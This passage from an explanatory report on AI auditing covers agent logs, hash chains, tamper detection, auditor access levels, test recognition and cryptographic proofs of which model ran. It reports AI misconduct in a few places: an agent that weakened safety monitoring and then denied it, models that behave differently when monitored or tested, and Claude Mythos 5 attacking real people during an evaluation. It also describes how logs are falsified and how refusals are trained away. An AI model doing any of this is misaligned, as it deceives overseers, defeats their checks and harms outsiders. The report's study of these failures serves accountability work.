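Outsiders can use these methods only if they have the training data, and most developers don't publish it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academic researchers, scores major AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues) reports an average score of 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

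The fall may be partly because the researchers revised the questions and added companies. Disclosure is still poor overall, particularly about the earliest stages of development. IBM's score suggests that secrecy is largely a choice, although a company whose customers are mostly other businesses may have more to gain from openness. The index measures only what companies make public, so a developer with a low score may still keep excellent records and show them to an auditor in private. A developer with a high score may have disclosed bad practices.

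### Why the same input can give different outputs

Investigators often want to repeat an event, but a language model may answer the same question differently each time. One reason is that the model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the program running it is usually designed to pick one at random according to those probabilities. If "suitable" has a probability of 0.6 and "unsuitable" has 0.4, two runs will produce different words 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48).

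Operators can make the program always choose the most probable token, but its output for the same prompt can still vary because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and gets 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of addition. A tiny difference in the result can change which token is most probable, and all the later text then depends on that token.

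In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab set a model to always choose the most probable token, asked it the same question 1,000 times, and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on other requests, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed the model, increasing the time for one test from 26 to 42 seconds.

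To reproduce the mortgage assistant's answer exactly, the bank would need the same weights, every layer of instructions, the full conversation, the catalogue entries the assistant looked up, the random numbers used to choose tokens, and software and hardware that add numbers in the same order. Reproducing the training would also require the same data in the same order. The bank controls only some of this, and it can't rerun a model that the provider has withdrawn.

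For many purposes, it is enough to know how often the assistant makes unsuitable recommendations. The bank could ask the customer's question 100 times and count them. If there are 30, the assistant has a clear tendency to make them. If there are none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would affect many people if thousands ask similar questions. Repeating the question cannot establish what the assistant told this customer, so the bank also needs a copy of the original answer.

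### Does traceability assign responsibility?

Traceability appeals to anyone who wants to hold somebody responsible. When one person broke a clear rule, such as the engineer who deleted the sentence without approval, a trace can be almost enough to establish who is responsible.

Tracing is less decisive when several organisations contribute to a failure. Suppose the provider's training left the base model too inclined to please users, a contractor supplied transcripts full of sales talk, and the bank deleted the rule against recommendations. The customer might have received good advice if any one of the three had acted differently. A perfect trace would list all three decisions and the people who made them, but it would not determine how to divide the blame. Ojewale and colleagues accept that assigning responsibility still requires judgement, and point out that failures often arise where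 one organisation's work meets another's.

The names in the records can also mislead. The committee head who approved version 3 may have had two days to read the test results and no power to delay the release. The approval record names that person but might not name the executive who set the deadline. Organisations could reduce this problem by also recording who set the conditions for a decision.

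Aviation also has many suppliers, but its rules settle who is responsible before any investigation. The company that applies for approval has to show that the aircraft is safe, including the parts it bought from others, so it has a strong reason to demand records from its suppliers. A bank that had to answer to customers for everything its assistant said would be in a similar position. It could refuse to buy a model unless the provider agreed to announce every change, keep old versions available for several years and show its training records to an independent examiner. A small bank may not have the bargaining power to get those terms from one of the largest AI companies, in which case a regulator would have to require them.

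## Records of what a system did

The records in the previous section show how developers built and approved a system, but not what it did on a particular day. Records of what it did become more important when the system can act. An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools, such as a database or an email account, by a program that carries out the actions the model specifies. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. A day later, the recipient complains that the email contained details the agent should have kept private.

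### Five questions about one email

The company now has five questions, and each depends on a different property of its records.

| Question | Property | What the company needs to have recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happened? | Action recoverability | The database query, what it returned, and the email's recipient and text |
| In what context? | Lifecycle coverage | Any blocked attempts, retries and approvals before the email went out |
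| Did it break policy? | Policy checkability | Every fact that the company's rules on customer data depend on |
| Who was responsible? | Responsibility attribution | The chain from the employee through the agent to the tool that sent the email |
| Can anyone trust the record? | Evidence integrity | Proof that nobody has changed the entries since |

A log can show that an action happened without recording enough to reconstruct it. Suppose an auditor needs to know each email's recipient, text, attachment and time. A log that records only the time of each email includes every email but only one of the four facts the auditor needs. Nian and colleagues therefore measure how many actions a log includes separately from how much it preserves about each.

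What happened before an action can change how it should be interpreted. Before sending an email, an agent might have written a draft that a policy check blocked, then reworded it and obtained a person's approval. If the log contained only the final email, a reviewer could not tell from it whether the message was routine or a successful attempt to get around the check.

The immediate sender is usually easy to identify, but the chain behind it may be long. For example, one agent may have passed the task to a second agent, which used an outside company's add-on that returned sensitive data. If the log starts with the second agent's request, the auditor can't tell who set the task or why the second agent used that add-on.

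Nian and colleagues argue that all five properties are necessary because each can be missing while the others are present. They don't formally prove that the list is complete, and they give no guidance on how much of each property is enough.

### When nobody can tell whether the agent broke a rule

Suppose the company requires a person to approve every email to an outside address before the agent sends it. Its log holds 10,000 events, including every query, draft and delivery, but has no field for approvals. The log would be identical whether or not someone approved the email, so no analysis of it can show whether anyone did.

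Nian and colleagues therefore allow three results when an auditor checks a rule against a log: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the rule is undecidable. They count a rule as undecidable when any field it requires is missing from every relevant entry. Logging more events without that field does not change the result.

This is slightly too strong as stated. If a rule requires both approval and encryption, an unencrypted email breaks it even if the log doesn't record approvals. But without that record, an auditor couldn't establish that any email complied.

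Zhao and colleagues (2026) continue the case in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* and show that an approval field may not be enough either. In this version, a person must approve the recipient and attachment through an authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions. For one email, the agent's log records the employee's confirmation in the agent's chat window, but the server's log contains no matching permission. If the server's log is complete for that period, the email broke the rule. For another email, the server's log for that hour was lost when the company moved its data. Whether that email broke the rule is undecidable, because the permission may have existed.

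These cases also show that a company's claims are easier to disprove than to confirm. Proof that one email was sent without approval would refute the claim that a person approved every email in March, while confirming the claim requires evidence about all of them. Even a valid permission doesn't show that the employee understood what they were approving.

The recipient's complaint may raise a question that is harder to answer than whether approval was given. A program can check whether a permission exists, but applying a rule such as "the email must not disclose more than the recipient needs" requires judgement. Nian and colleagues restrict their framework to rules that a machine can check. A good record would let a person read the email and the customer's file and decide whether the email broke the rule, but it would not automate that decision.

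### Hash chains and signatures

An employee who wanted to hide the disclosure might edit the log. A *hash* makes such edits detectable because it is a checksum calculated so that finding different data with the same checksum is practically impossible. In a *hash chain*, each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash.

Suppose the log has three entries and someone changes the second from "policy check blocks the draft" to "policy check passes the draft". The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

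| Original entry | What its hash covers | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Agent reads the customer's record | Entry 1 | 4f2a | 4f2a |
| 2. Policy check blocks the draft | Entry 2 and the hash of entry 1 | b81c | 71e3 |
| 3. Agent sends a reworded email | Entry 3 and the hash of entry 2 | 09de | c5a0 |

An auditor who recalculates the hashes gets 71e3 for entry 2, finds b81c in the log, and knows that something has changed. The employee could replace b81c with 71e3, but then the hash of entry 3 would be wrong. To hide the edit, they would have to replace every later hash as well.

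Someone with full control of the log can do that, and the new chain will be consistent. The auditor can detect the change only by comparing the new chain's final hash with a copy of the original, 09de, kept somewhere the employee can't reach. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for authorising agents' actions that lets operators store the final hash outside the system for this reason.

Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) tested a signed hash chain and found that it detected changed entries and forged signatures but not entries missing from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. If the employee removed entry 3, the remaining log would pass every check and make it look as if the agent never sent an email after the policy check blocked its draft.

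A *digital signature* makes a log harder to rewrite. The logging system calculates the signature from an entry and a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. An intruder without the secret key can recalculate hashes but can't produce valid signatures. But the company that holds the key could sign a rewritten log, and a signature doesn't show whether anyone changed the log before it was signed.

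Nian and colleagues rank a log's protection against later changes from 0 to 3: none, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained, and signed. Even the highest level doesn't establish that the log was complete or true to begin with. If an agent sends an email without logging it, every hash and signature in the log will still be valid.

### Why the agent should not keep the only record

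Most agents' logs come from the *harness*, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain makes such a log trustworthy. They altered a harness so that it left the model's reply out of its log in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had not written in another 14. The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

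Ordinary faults can also leave records incomplete. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool request at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single request, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs looked complete but, for this or a similar reason, lacked requests that the model had made.

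An agent's own description of its actions is not reliable either. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so.

Careful readers often miss alterations to a log. Dai and colleagues made one inconspicuous change to each of 115 logs and asked language models and people to spot the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals, while panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%.

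A separate record works much better. Dai and colleagues ran each agent in a controlled environment that recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, every process the harness started and every file it changed. A program then compared this record with the harness's own log, treating anything missing from the log as an omission and anything found only in the log as an invention or alteration. In a test whose rules the researchers fixed in advance, the program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

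The outside record must cover actions as well as messages. In another experiment, a modified harness changed a failed software test to a pass before either the model or the log received the result. The outside record of messages contained the same false result. The exit code that the test program returned to the operating system exposed the change in all 11 runs where the software test had failed.

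For the customer email, the natural outside record is the log of the company's mail gateway, the server that all its outgoing email passes through. Zhao and colleagues imagine a month in which the agent's signed log contains three emails with attachments and the gateway's log contains four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, someone may have deleted the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The company can't tell which from the mismatch, but it would never have known about the fourth email from the agent's log alone. If the gateway also recorded which program sent each email, the company could tell whether the agent sent the fourth.

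A mail gateway is outside the agent but still inside the company, so it doesn't protect against a company that falsifies both the agent's and the gateway's logs. Dai and colleagues addressed this by retrieving the model provider's copies of 708 exchanges, which matched their own records exactly. Such copies prove what the model received and wrote, but not that an email arrived.

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. A language model made these judgements by reading the source code, and a model from another company also found no such record.

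### Checking, blocking and recovering

A company can prepare for the email incident before it deploys the agent, intervene when the agent tries to send the email, or try to reconstruct events afterwards. Nian and colleagues argue that it needs to do all three, because it can't predict every action before deployment or recover unrecorded facts afterwards. They offer evidence for each stage.

Their evidence on preparation comes from a program that scans an agent's code and settings for security flaws, such as passwords stored in files. It found 617 problems in six well-known open-source projects and classed 269 of them as critical. About 64% involved tools that accept input from the model without checking it. An attacker who controls this input might be able to alter or bypass the logs, but the scan did not measure whether the projects' logs were good enough for an audit.

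The count is also uncertain. In *Agent Audit*, Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) report that the scanner found 40 of 42 known flaws in their own test set, with 6 false alarms. But when they ran a later version on OpenClaw, a popular AI assistant, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of its 680 findings as probable false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw is designed to give add-ons broad permissions. The 617 problems may include many false alarms of this kind, and only 134 of them were in the scanner's highest confidence category.

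The evidence on intervention is stronger. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, built a program that intercepts each tool request before it runs, much as a shield does for a robot. It works in four steps:

1. It extracts all the text in the request, including text nested inside other data.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns associated with attacks or leaks, such as commands hidden in a database query or card numbers in a message.
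3. It applies the company's rules and then allows the request, blocks it, or holds it for a person to decide.
4. It adds the request and the decision to a signed hash chain.

The check took a median of 8.3 milliseconds on a local computer, while a language model typically takes at least a second to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a collection the researchers built from known techniques, but this result is little evidence of how it would handle new ones. It also raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless requests, or 1.2%. At that rate, an agent that makes 10,000 requests a day would cause 120 false alarms. All six were legitimate database queries with an "or" condition, so a company that uses many such queries can expect a higher rate.

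Whether the check would have stopped the customer email depends on the company's rules. The patterns could catch a card number, but probably not a sentence mentioning that a customer is three months behind on payments. A rule that holds all outside email for approval would stop both, but someone would have to spend time reviewing the emails. Neither would help if the agent could reach the mail server without going through the check.

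The evidence on reconstructing what a system did concerns text whose logs have been lost. Suppose one agent summarised a customer's file, another wrote an email, and a third added recommendations, but only the email survives. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) give each agent a secret key that slightly changes how likely it is to choose certain tokens. In a simplified version, a key favours half of all tokens at each step. Ordinary text would contain about 50 favoured tokens in every 100, while text from the agent with that key might contain 65. An auditor who holds the keys scores each stretch of text against all of them and looks for places where the best-matching key changes.

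In tests with four to six agents, this method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent from the final text alone. That is useful, but a modest improvement over a conventional method that used no hidden signal and got 73% to 77% right by comparing the text with a profile of each agent.

The researchers also tested the harder task of naming the agent that caused a failure. When the transcript identified every agent, existing diagnostic methods using the hidden signals were right 33% to 54% of the time. With all identifiers removed, the same methods were right 22% to 24% of the time with the signals and 0% to 4% without them. Much of the difficulty is therefore in diagnosing the failure, even when it is clear which agent wrote what. The signals also have to be in place before the incident, heavy rewriting weakens them, and they can't show whether anyone approved the email.

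Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their group built all three tools and that they never tested a complete audit. They examined only open-source projects. Nobody has yet shown that an investigator could use this approach to reach a sound verdict on all five questions for a real incident like the email.

No outside group appears to have repeated the three tests, although some have reported comparable results. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports a delay of less than a millisecond for applying rules to a tool request, and *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* reports about 0.17 milliseconds for all its checks. These measurements cover different steps, so they don't show which system is faster, but they make it fairly safe to conclude that speed is not the main obstacle. Dai and colleagues, a different group, examined agents' records directly, so their study is better evidence than the security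 scan that those records are inadequate.

### Privacy and cost

A log complete enough for someone to investigate the email would contain the customer's record, the draft and the final text. It would therefore hold another copy of the information the agent should not have disclosed, and more people might have access to it. Nian and colleagues accept that this can conflict with laws that require organisations to keep as little personal data as they can. They suggest several remedies but don't test how much evidence each one preserves.

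*Selective recording* keeps only the fields that the company's rules require, such as the recipient, the time and the approval. Zhao and colleagues recommend it for outside records like the gateway's. It takes little storage and exposes little information, but somebody has to predict what an investigator will ask. If the company didn't expect a disclosure and so didn't keep the text, nobody can recover it from the log.

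*Redaction* keeps the text for a limited time and then removes it. In an ordinary hash chain, this would look like tampering. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating each entry's hash from a hash of the content instead of the content itself. The company can then destroy the content, record that it did so, and still verify the chain. If the recipient complains later, the company can prove that the agent sent an email and who approved it, but can't produce the text from its log.

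*Hashed summaries* store a hash of the text instead of the text itself. This suits the email case well because the recipient still has a copy. An auditor can hash that copy and compare the result with the hash in the log. A match shows that the recipient hasn't changed the text. If no copy survives, an auditor can't tell from the hash what the email disclosed.

Hashes also don't protect short or predictable data. There are only a billion possible nine-digit customer numbers, so a computer can hash all of them quickly and find the one that matches. Adding a random value to the number before hashing it prevents this, as long as the company keeps the value secret. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends publishing hashes where the operator can't alter them and keeping sensitive records private.

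For agents that handle customer data, it seems best to keep recipients, times and approvals in readable form, encrypt the message texts, and store hashes of everything with an outside party. The company could delete the texts after a fixed period, which should be longer than customers usually take to complain.

Storage adds to the cost but is probably affordable. The outside record that Dai and colleagues kept needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checked. In practice it took up 2.78 times as much, because some harnesses rewrote their entire log at every step. Staff time may cost more. Zhao and colleagues suggest letting people approve a defined batch of emails at once, since people who are asked about each email may approve without reading.

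### Standards for logs

The technical standards for logging are still unfinished. According to Zhao and colleagues, ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging in AI systems, was at the final-draft stage in late September 2026, and a European standard, EN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. VDE, a German engineering association, describes the European draft as covering how to choose which events to log, what the organisation using a system should monitor, and special provisions for identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The European standard is meant to support the EU's legal duty to log.

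Several proposals deal specifically with agents, including two drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format with hash chains, optional signatures, and hashes in place of sensitive inputs and outputs. According to the other draft, existing logs often capture isolated events and should link what the user wanted, who delegated the task, what permission they gave and what the agent did. Anyone can submit such drafts, and most have no official standing.

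An IETF working group has adopted a draft on agents' identities and permissions. The September 2026 version, which Zhao and colleagues examined, requires logs that reveal tampering and lists seven fields that every entry must contain. These include the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. A company could therefore record all seven and still be unable to tell from its log where an agent had sent a customer's information.

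## What auditors can establish with different kinds of access

An auditor can use a company's logs, model and training data, or consult the people who built the model, only if the company or a law allows it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by what the auditor can access. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the weights and activations and train the model further. What the paper calls outside-the-box access covers code, documents, training data and internal test results, and can include help from the developer's staff.

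The table applies these categories to the bank's neural network.

| Access | Claims it can support | Claims it can't support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | The network refuses one group more often than another on a set of test applications. A particular failure is possible. | No application triggers a failure. The fault comes from the training data. |
| White-box | A guided search for the worst inputs found no failure. For a small network, no input in a defined set breaks a rule. | The bank knew about a fault. Staff follow the network's advice. |
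| Documents, data and staff | The training data had few statements in one format. Internal tests found a fault before release. | The network behaves as the documents describe. |

White-box access helps most when an auditor is looking for rare failures. A small photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. To learn how each one affects the output, an auditor with black-box access could change them one at a time and run the network about 150,000 times. An auditor with the weights can calculate all the effects by working through the network once forwards and once backwards, then change every number in the direction that makes a failure more likely. This is harder with text, because a word can't change by a tiny amount, but Casper and colleagues describe several ways around the problem. They also note that some of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on openly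 available models and then reused.

Permission to train the model further can help auditors find dangerous abilities hidden by refusals. Developers often train a model to refuse dangerous requests without removing the underlying ability, and further training on a small number of examples can undo the refusals. An auditor who can only ask the model questions may see only refusals.

Casper and colleagues also expect a lot from tools that read activations. In one of their examples, an auditor checks whether a language model panders to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. This is right in principle, but a classifier can also fail because it is a poor one. In the largest comparison of tools for finding hidden behaviours,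 described earlier, the best tools only generated prompts. The case for white-box access now seems to depend more on attacks and further training than on reading activations.

Auditors can learn things from documents and data that they can't learn by testing the model. An auditor who knows that the training data was labelled by an unrepresentative group knows which biases to test for. Internal test results show what the developer has already checked and how it responded to what it found. However, these documents may not exist. Verma and colleagues report that developers often treat documentation as optional and too time-consuming.

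*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it works for any kind of system, carries less risk than stronger access, and gives evidence about the system itself instead of a description of it. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since neither paper treats documents as a substitute for tests. An auditor checking whether the bank discriminates would probably learn more from 10,000 real applications and the network's answers than from the network's weights.

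### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 randomly chosen applications through the network and finds no failures, such as refusals that break the bank's own policy. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If a system fails at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent tests is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who sees no failures in that many tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. (Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same limit.) But a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean about 1,000 failures in a million decisions. To bring the limit down to one failure in a million, the auditor would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

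The limit is much weaker for small groups. If 2% of applicants belong to a minority, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 60 of them. If tests on those 60 find no failures, the auditor can conclude only that the failure rate for that group is below about 5%. An auditor who cares about the group should test more of its members than a random sample would include.

The calculation also depends on the tests resembling real use. Suppose all 3,000 test applications came with bank statements in the usual format, but 10% of real customers have statements in another format, and the network fails on 5% of those. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%, or 5,000 in a million decisions, which is five times the auditor's limit.

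Even a representative sample of inputs doesn't show whether someone looking for a failure could find one. If a model misbehaves only when a message contains a particular odd phrase, random tests will almost never include that phrase, but a person who knows it can cause the failure every time. Casper and colleagues have such cases in mind when they write that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

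"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" concludes that audit reports should state what access the auditors had and which methods they used. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether auditors who found no failures had asked the model 3,000 questions or spent three months examining its weights.

### When the tested system differs from the deployed one

Black-box audits may not show how a system behaves in practice, because the system the auditor tests may not be the one people use, or may behave differently outside the test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* therefore goes too far in describing the results of these audits as guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice.

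The model an auditor tests may differ from the one customers use, most simply because the developer supplies another version. This can be fraud, but it can also happen because someone updates the model a week after the audit or tests it without the filters and system instructions that customers get. An intermediary can also switch models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a service that is supposed to pass users' questions to one model but secretly uses another to save money. Users can't reliably detect this from the answers.

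An auditor with access to the bank's network can rerun past decisions to check whether a different model made them. If one did, and it disagrees with the audited model in 1% of cases, a random sample of 300 decisions would reveal at least one mismatch about 95% of the time. This works only if the network always gives the same answer for the same input and the stored decisions are genuine, which signed logs help to show.

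A system can also recognise a test and behave differently during it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites as a warning the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which the company's diesel cars ran software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers programmed that behaviour deliberately, and the disguised models that fool LIME and SHAP are also built deliberately. Large language models, however, can recognise tests without being designed to.

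The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, warns that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected. Models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored, according to a summary of the findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

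Tests provide less evidence about a model's behaviour in ordinary use if the model can recognise them. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. If it passes 3,000 tests, only about 300 of them are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, so the upper limit the auditor can put on its failure rate there rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the model recognises every test, the auditor can't use the results to set any limit.

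Auditors therefore need to measure how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, as well as how often the model recognises one. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators with tools for reading the model's activations found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An auditor could estimate the effect by running the same scenarios with and without the details that reveal the test, although it is hard to be sure of removing them all.

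Without such estimates, a good result could mean either that the model behaves well or that it recognised the test. In July 2026, during an AISI security evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or the models recognising the test explains the improvement. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

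A developer can similarly dispute bad results by saying that the model thought nobody would be hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of the July evaluation. The model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that wrongly decides it is in a simulation can do real damage.

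### Proving which model ran

Cryptography can rule out substitution without showing anyone the model. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues argue that publishing the source code behind automated decisions is often undesirable, because people could game the rules, and doesn't prove that the published code made a particular decision. They propose that organisations instead use cryptography to prove "procedural regularity", meaning that an organisation fixed its procedure in advance and applied the same one to everybody.

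Their approach needs two tools. A *commitment* works like a sealed envelope. The bank combines the network's weights with a long random number and publishes a hash of the result, which hides the weights but stops the bank from swapping them later. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a refused applicant, the statement would be

there are weights w and a random number r such that hash(w, r) = c and f(w, x) = y

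where c is the published hash, x is the application and y is the refusal. The applicant learns that the committed network produced the refusal, but learns nothing else about the weights.

To make such a proof, a program rewrites the calculation as additions and multiplications. For steps that don't fit this form, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, it proves that each step matches an entry in a table. It then encodes the calculation as polynomials, which are formulas such as 3x² + 2x + 1, and commits to them. The checker asks for their values at a few random points. A few points are enough because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If a false calculation leads to a wrong polynomial of degree one million and the checker picks from a billion billion points, one check misses the error with a probability of at most one in a trillion. Random numbers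 mixed into the calculation prevent the values from revealing the weights.

Proofs for large models have become much faster. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported a proof for a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. FlashProve, a prototype Anthropic released in November 2026 with researchers from several universities and companies, works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives its speed as 110 tokens per second on a single H100, a common AI chip. At that rate, a text of 1,100 tokens takes 10 seconds. Comparing the models by total size slightly overstates the improvement, because Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token.

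Proving an answer still adds a large overhead, which *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts at 70 to 95 times. Few companies would want to prove every answer, but they could prove a sample. If a proof takes 80 times as much work as an answer, proving one answer in 1,000 adds 8% to the total work. The provider has to commit to all its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will pick, because otherwise it could use the right model only for those. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a system called Immaculate that makes this commitment with a hash chain. They conclude that full proofs make most sense for audits on demand, and compare them with methods that have less overhead, such as secure hardware, which the auditor has to trust.

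Researchers can also prove facts about training. ZKAudit, another system that Scaramuzza and colleagues describe, can show that a model was trained on a particular committed dataset and answer questions about that dataset, such as whether it includes copyrighted material, without revealing the data. Its examples include a recommendation system and a small image network, both far smaller than a leading language model.

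A valid proof leaves most of an auditor's other questions unanswered. The bank could commit to a discriminatory network and correctly prove that it applied the same network to everyone. Proofs can cover a numerical fairness measure, such as equal approval rates, but people still have to choose the measure. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a proof shows only that the same model ran in the test and in deployment.

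### Developers' reasons for limiting access

Developers give three main reasons for limiting auditors' access. A leaked model could help criminals, since anyone with the weights can remove its safeguards through further training. Weights, code and training methods are trade secrets. Training data may contain personal information that the company has no right to share.

Casper and colleagues describe ways to give auditors more access while limiting the risk of leaks. A developer can let auditors run white-box tests through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights. Auditors can also develop their tests on a mock version of the model and have the developer run them on the real one, or they can work on site, as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Financial auditors already handle secrets under confidentiality agreements and legal penalties.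 Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, because competitors try to hire them.

These replies are strong on trade secrets but less complete on security. Casper and colleagues admit that some harmless-looking requests, such as asking for the product of weights and activations, could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. They suggest having someone settle disputes over particular requests. On-site work protects the weights better, but each additional person with access is still a risk. The harm from a leak depends on the system. A leaked credit model would mostly hurt the bank, but a model that can find security flaws could hurt many people if it leaked.

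Privacy is often the hardest of the three to settle, because auditors need to know people's ethnicity or sex to measure discrimination. One option is to give auditors supervised access to the records. Scaramuzza and colleagues also describe a scheme that calculates fairness measures from encrypted records, which its designers have run with over 1,000 participants.

Companies also have reasons to refuse access that they are less likely to mention. An audit might reveal poor performance or careless management and lead to lawsuits. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's argument is fair for measuring average performance, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse other kinds of access.

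### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced one of the first laws to require audits of commercial AI. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool. For each sex and ethnic group, the auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If white applicants have the highest rate, at 40%, and the tool selects 30% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.75. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum.

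This audit needs only a table of outcomes. It can reveal a disparity, but it can't show whether the tool picks people who are good at the job, and it doesn't cover age or disability.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. That may be because the tools are fair, or because employers with bad results stopped using the tools or decided that the law didn't apply.

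Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked in or studied this system for *Auditing Work* (2024). They found that auditors also struggled to get data from employers and software vendors, and that people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

The city did little to make up for this. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency enforcing the law relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, three quarters of the calls did not reach the right agency. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same 32.

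More access for auditors would not have fixed most of these problems. The law lets employers decide whether it applies to them, and applicants who don't know that a tool rejected them have no reason to complain.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

When Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024, the known external audits of leading models relied on black-box access and a few documents. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies.

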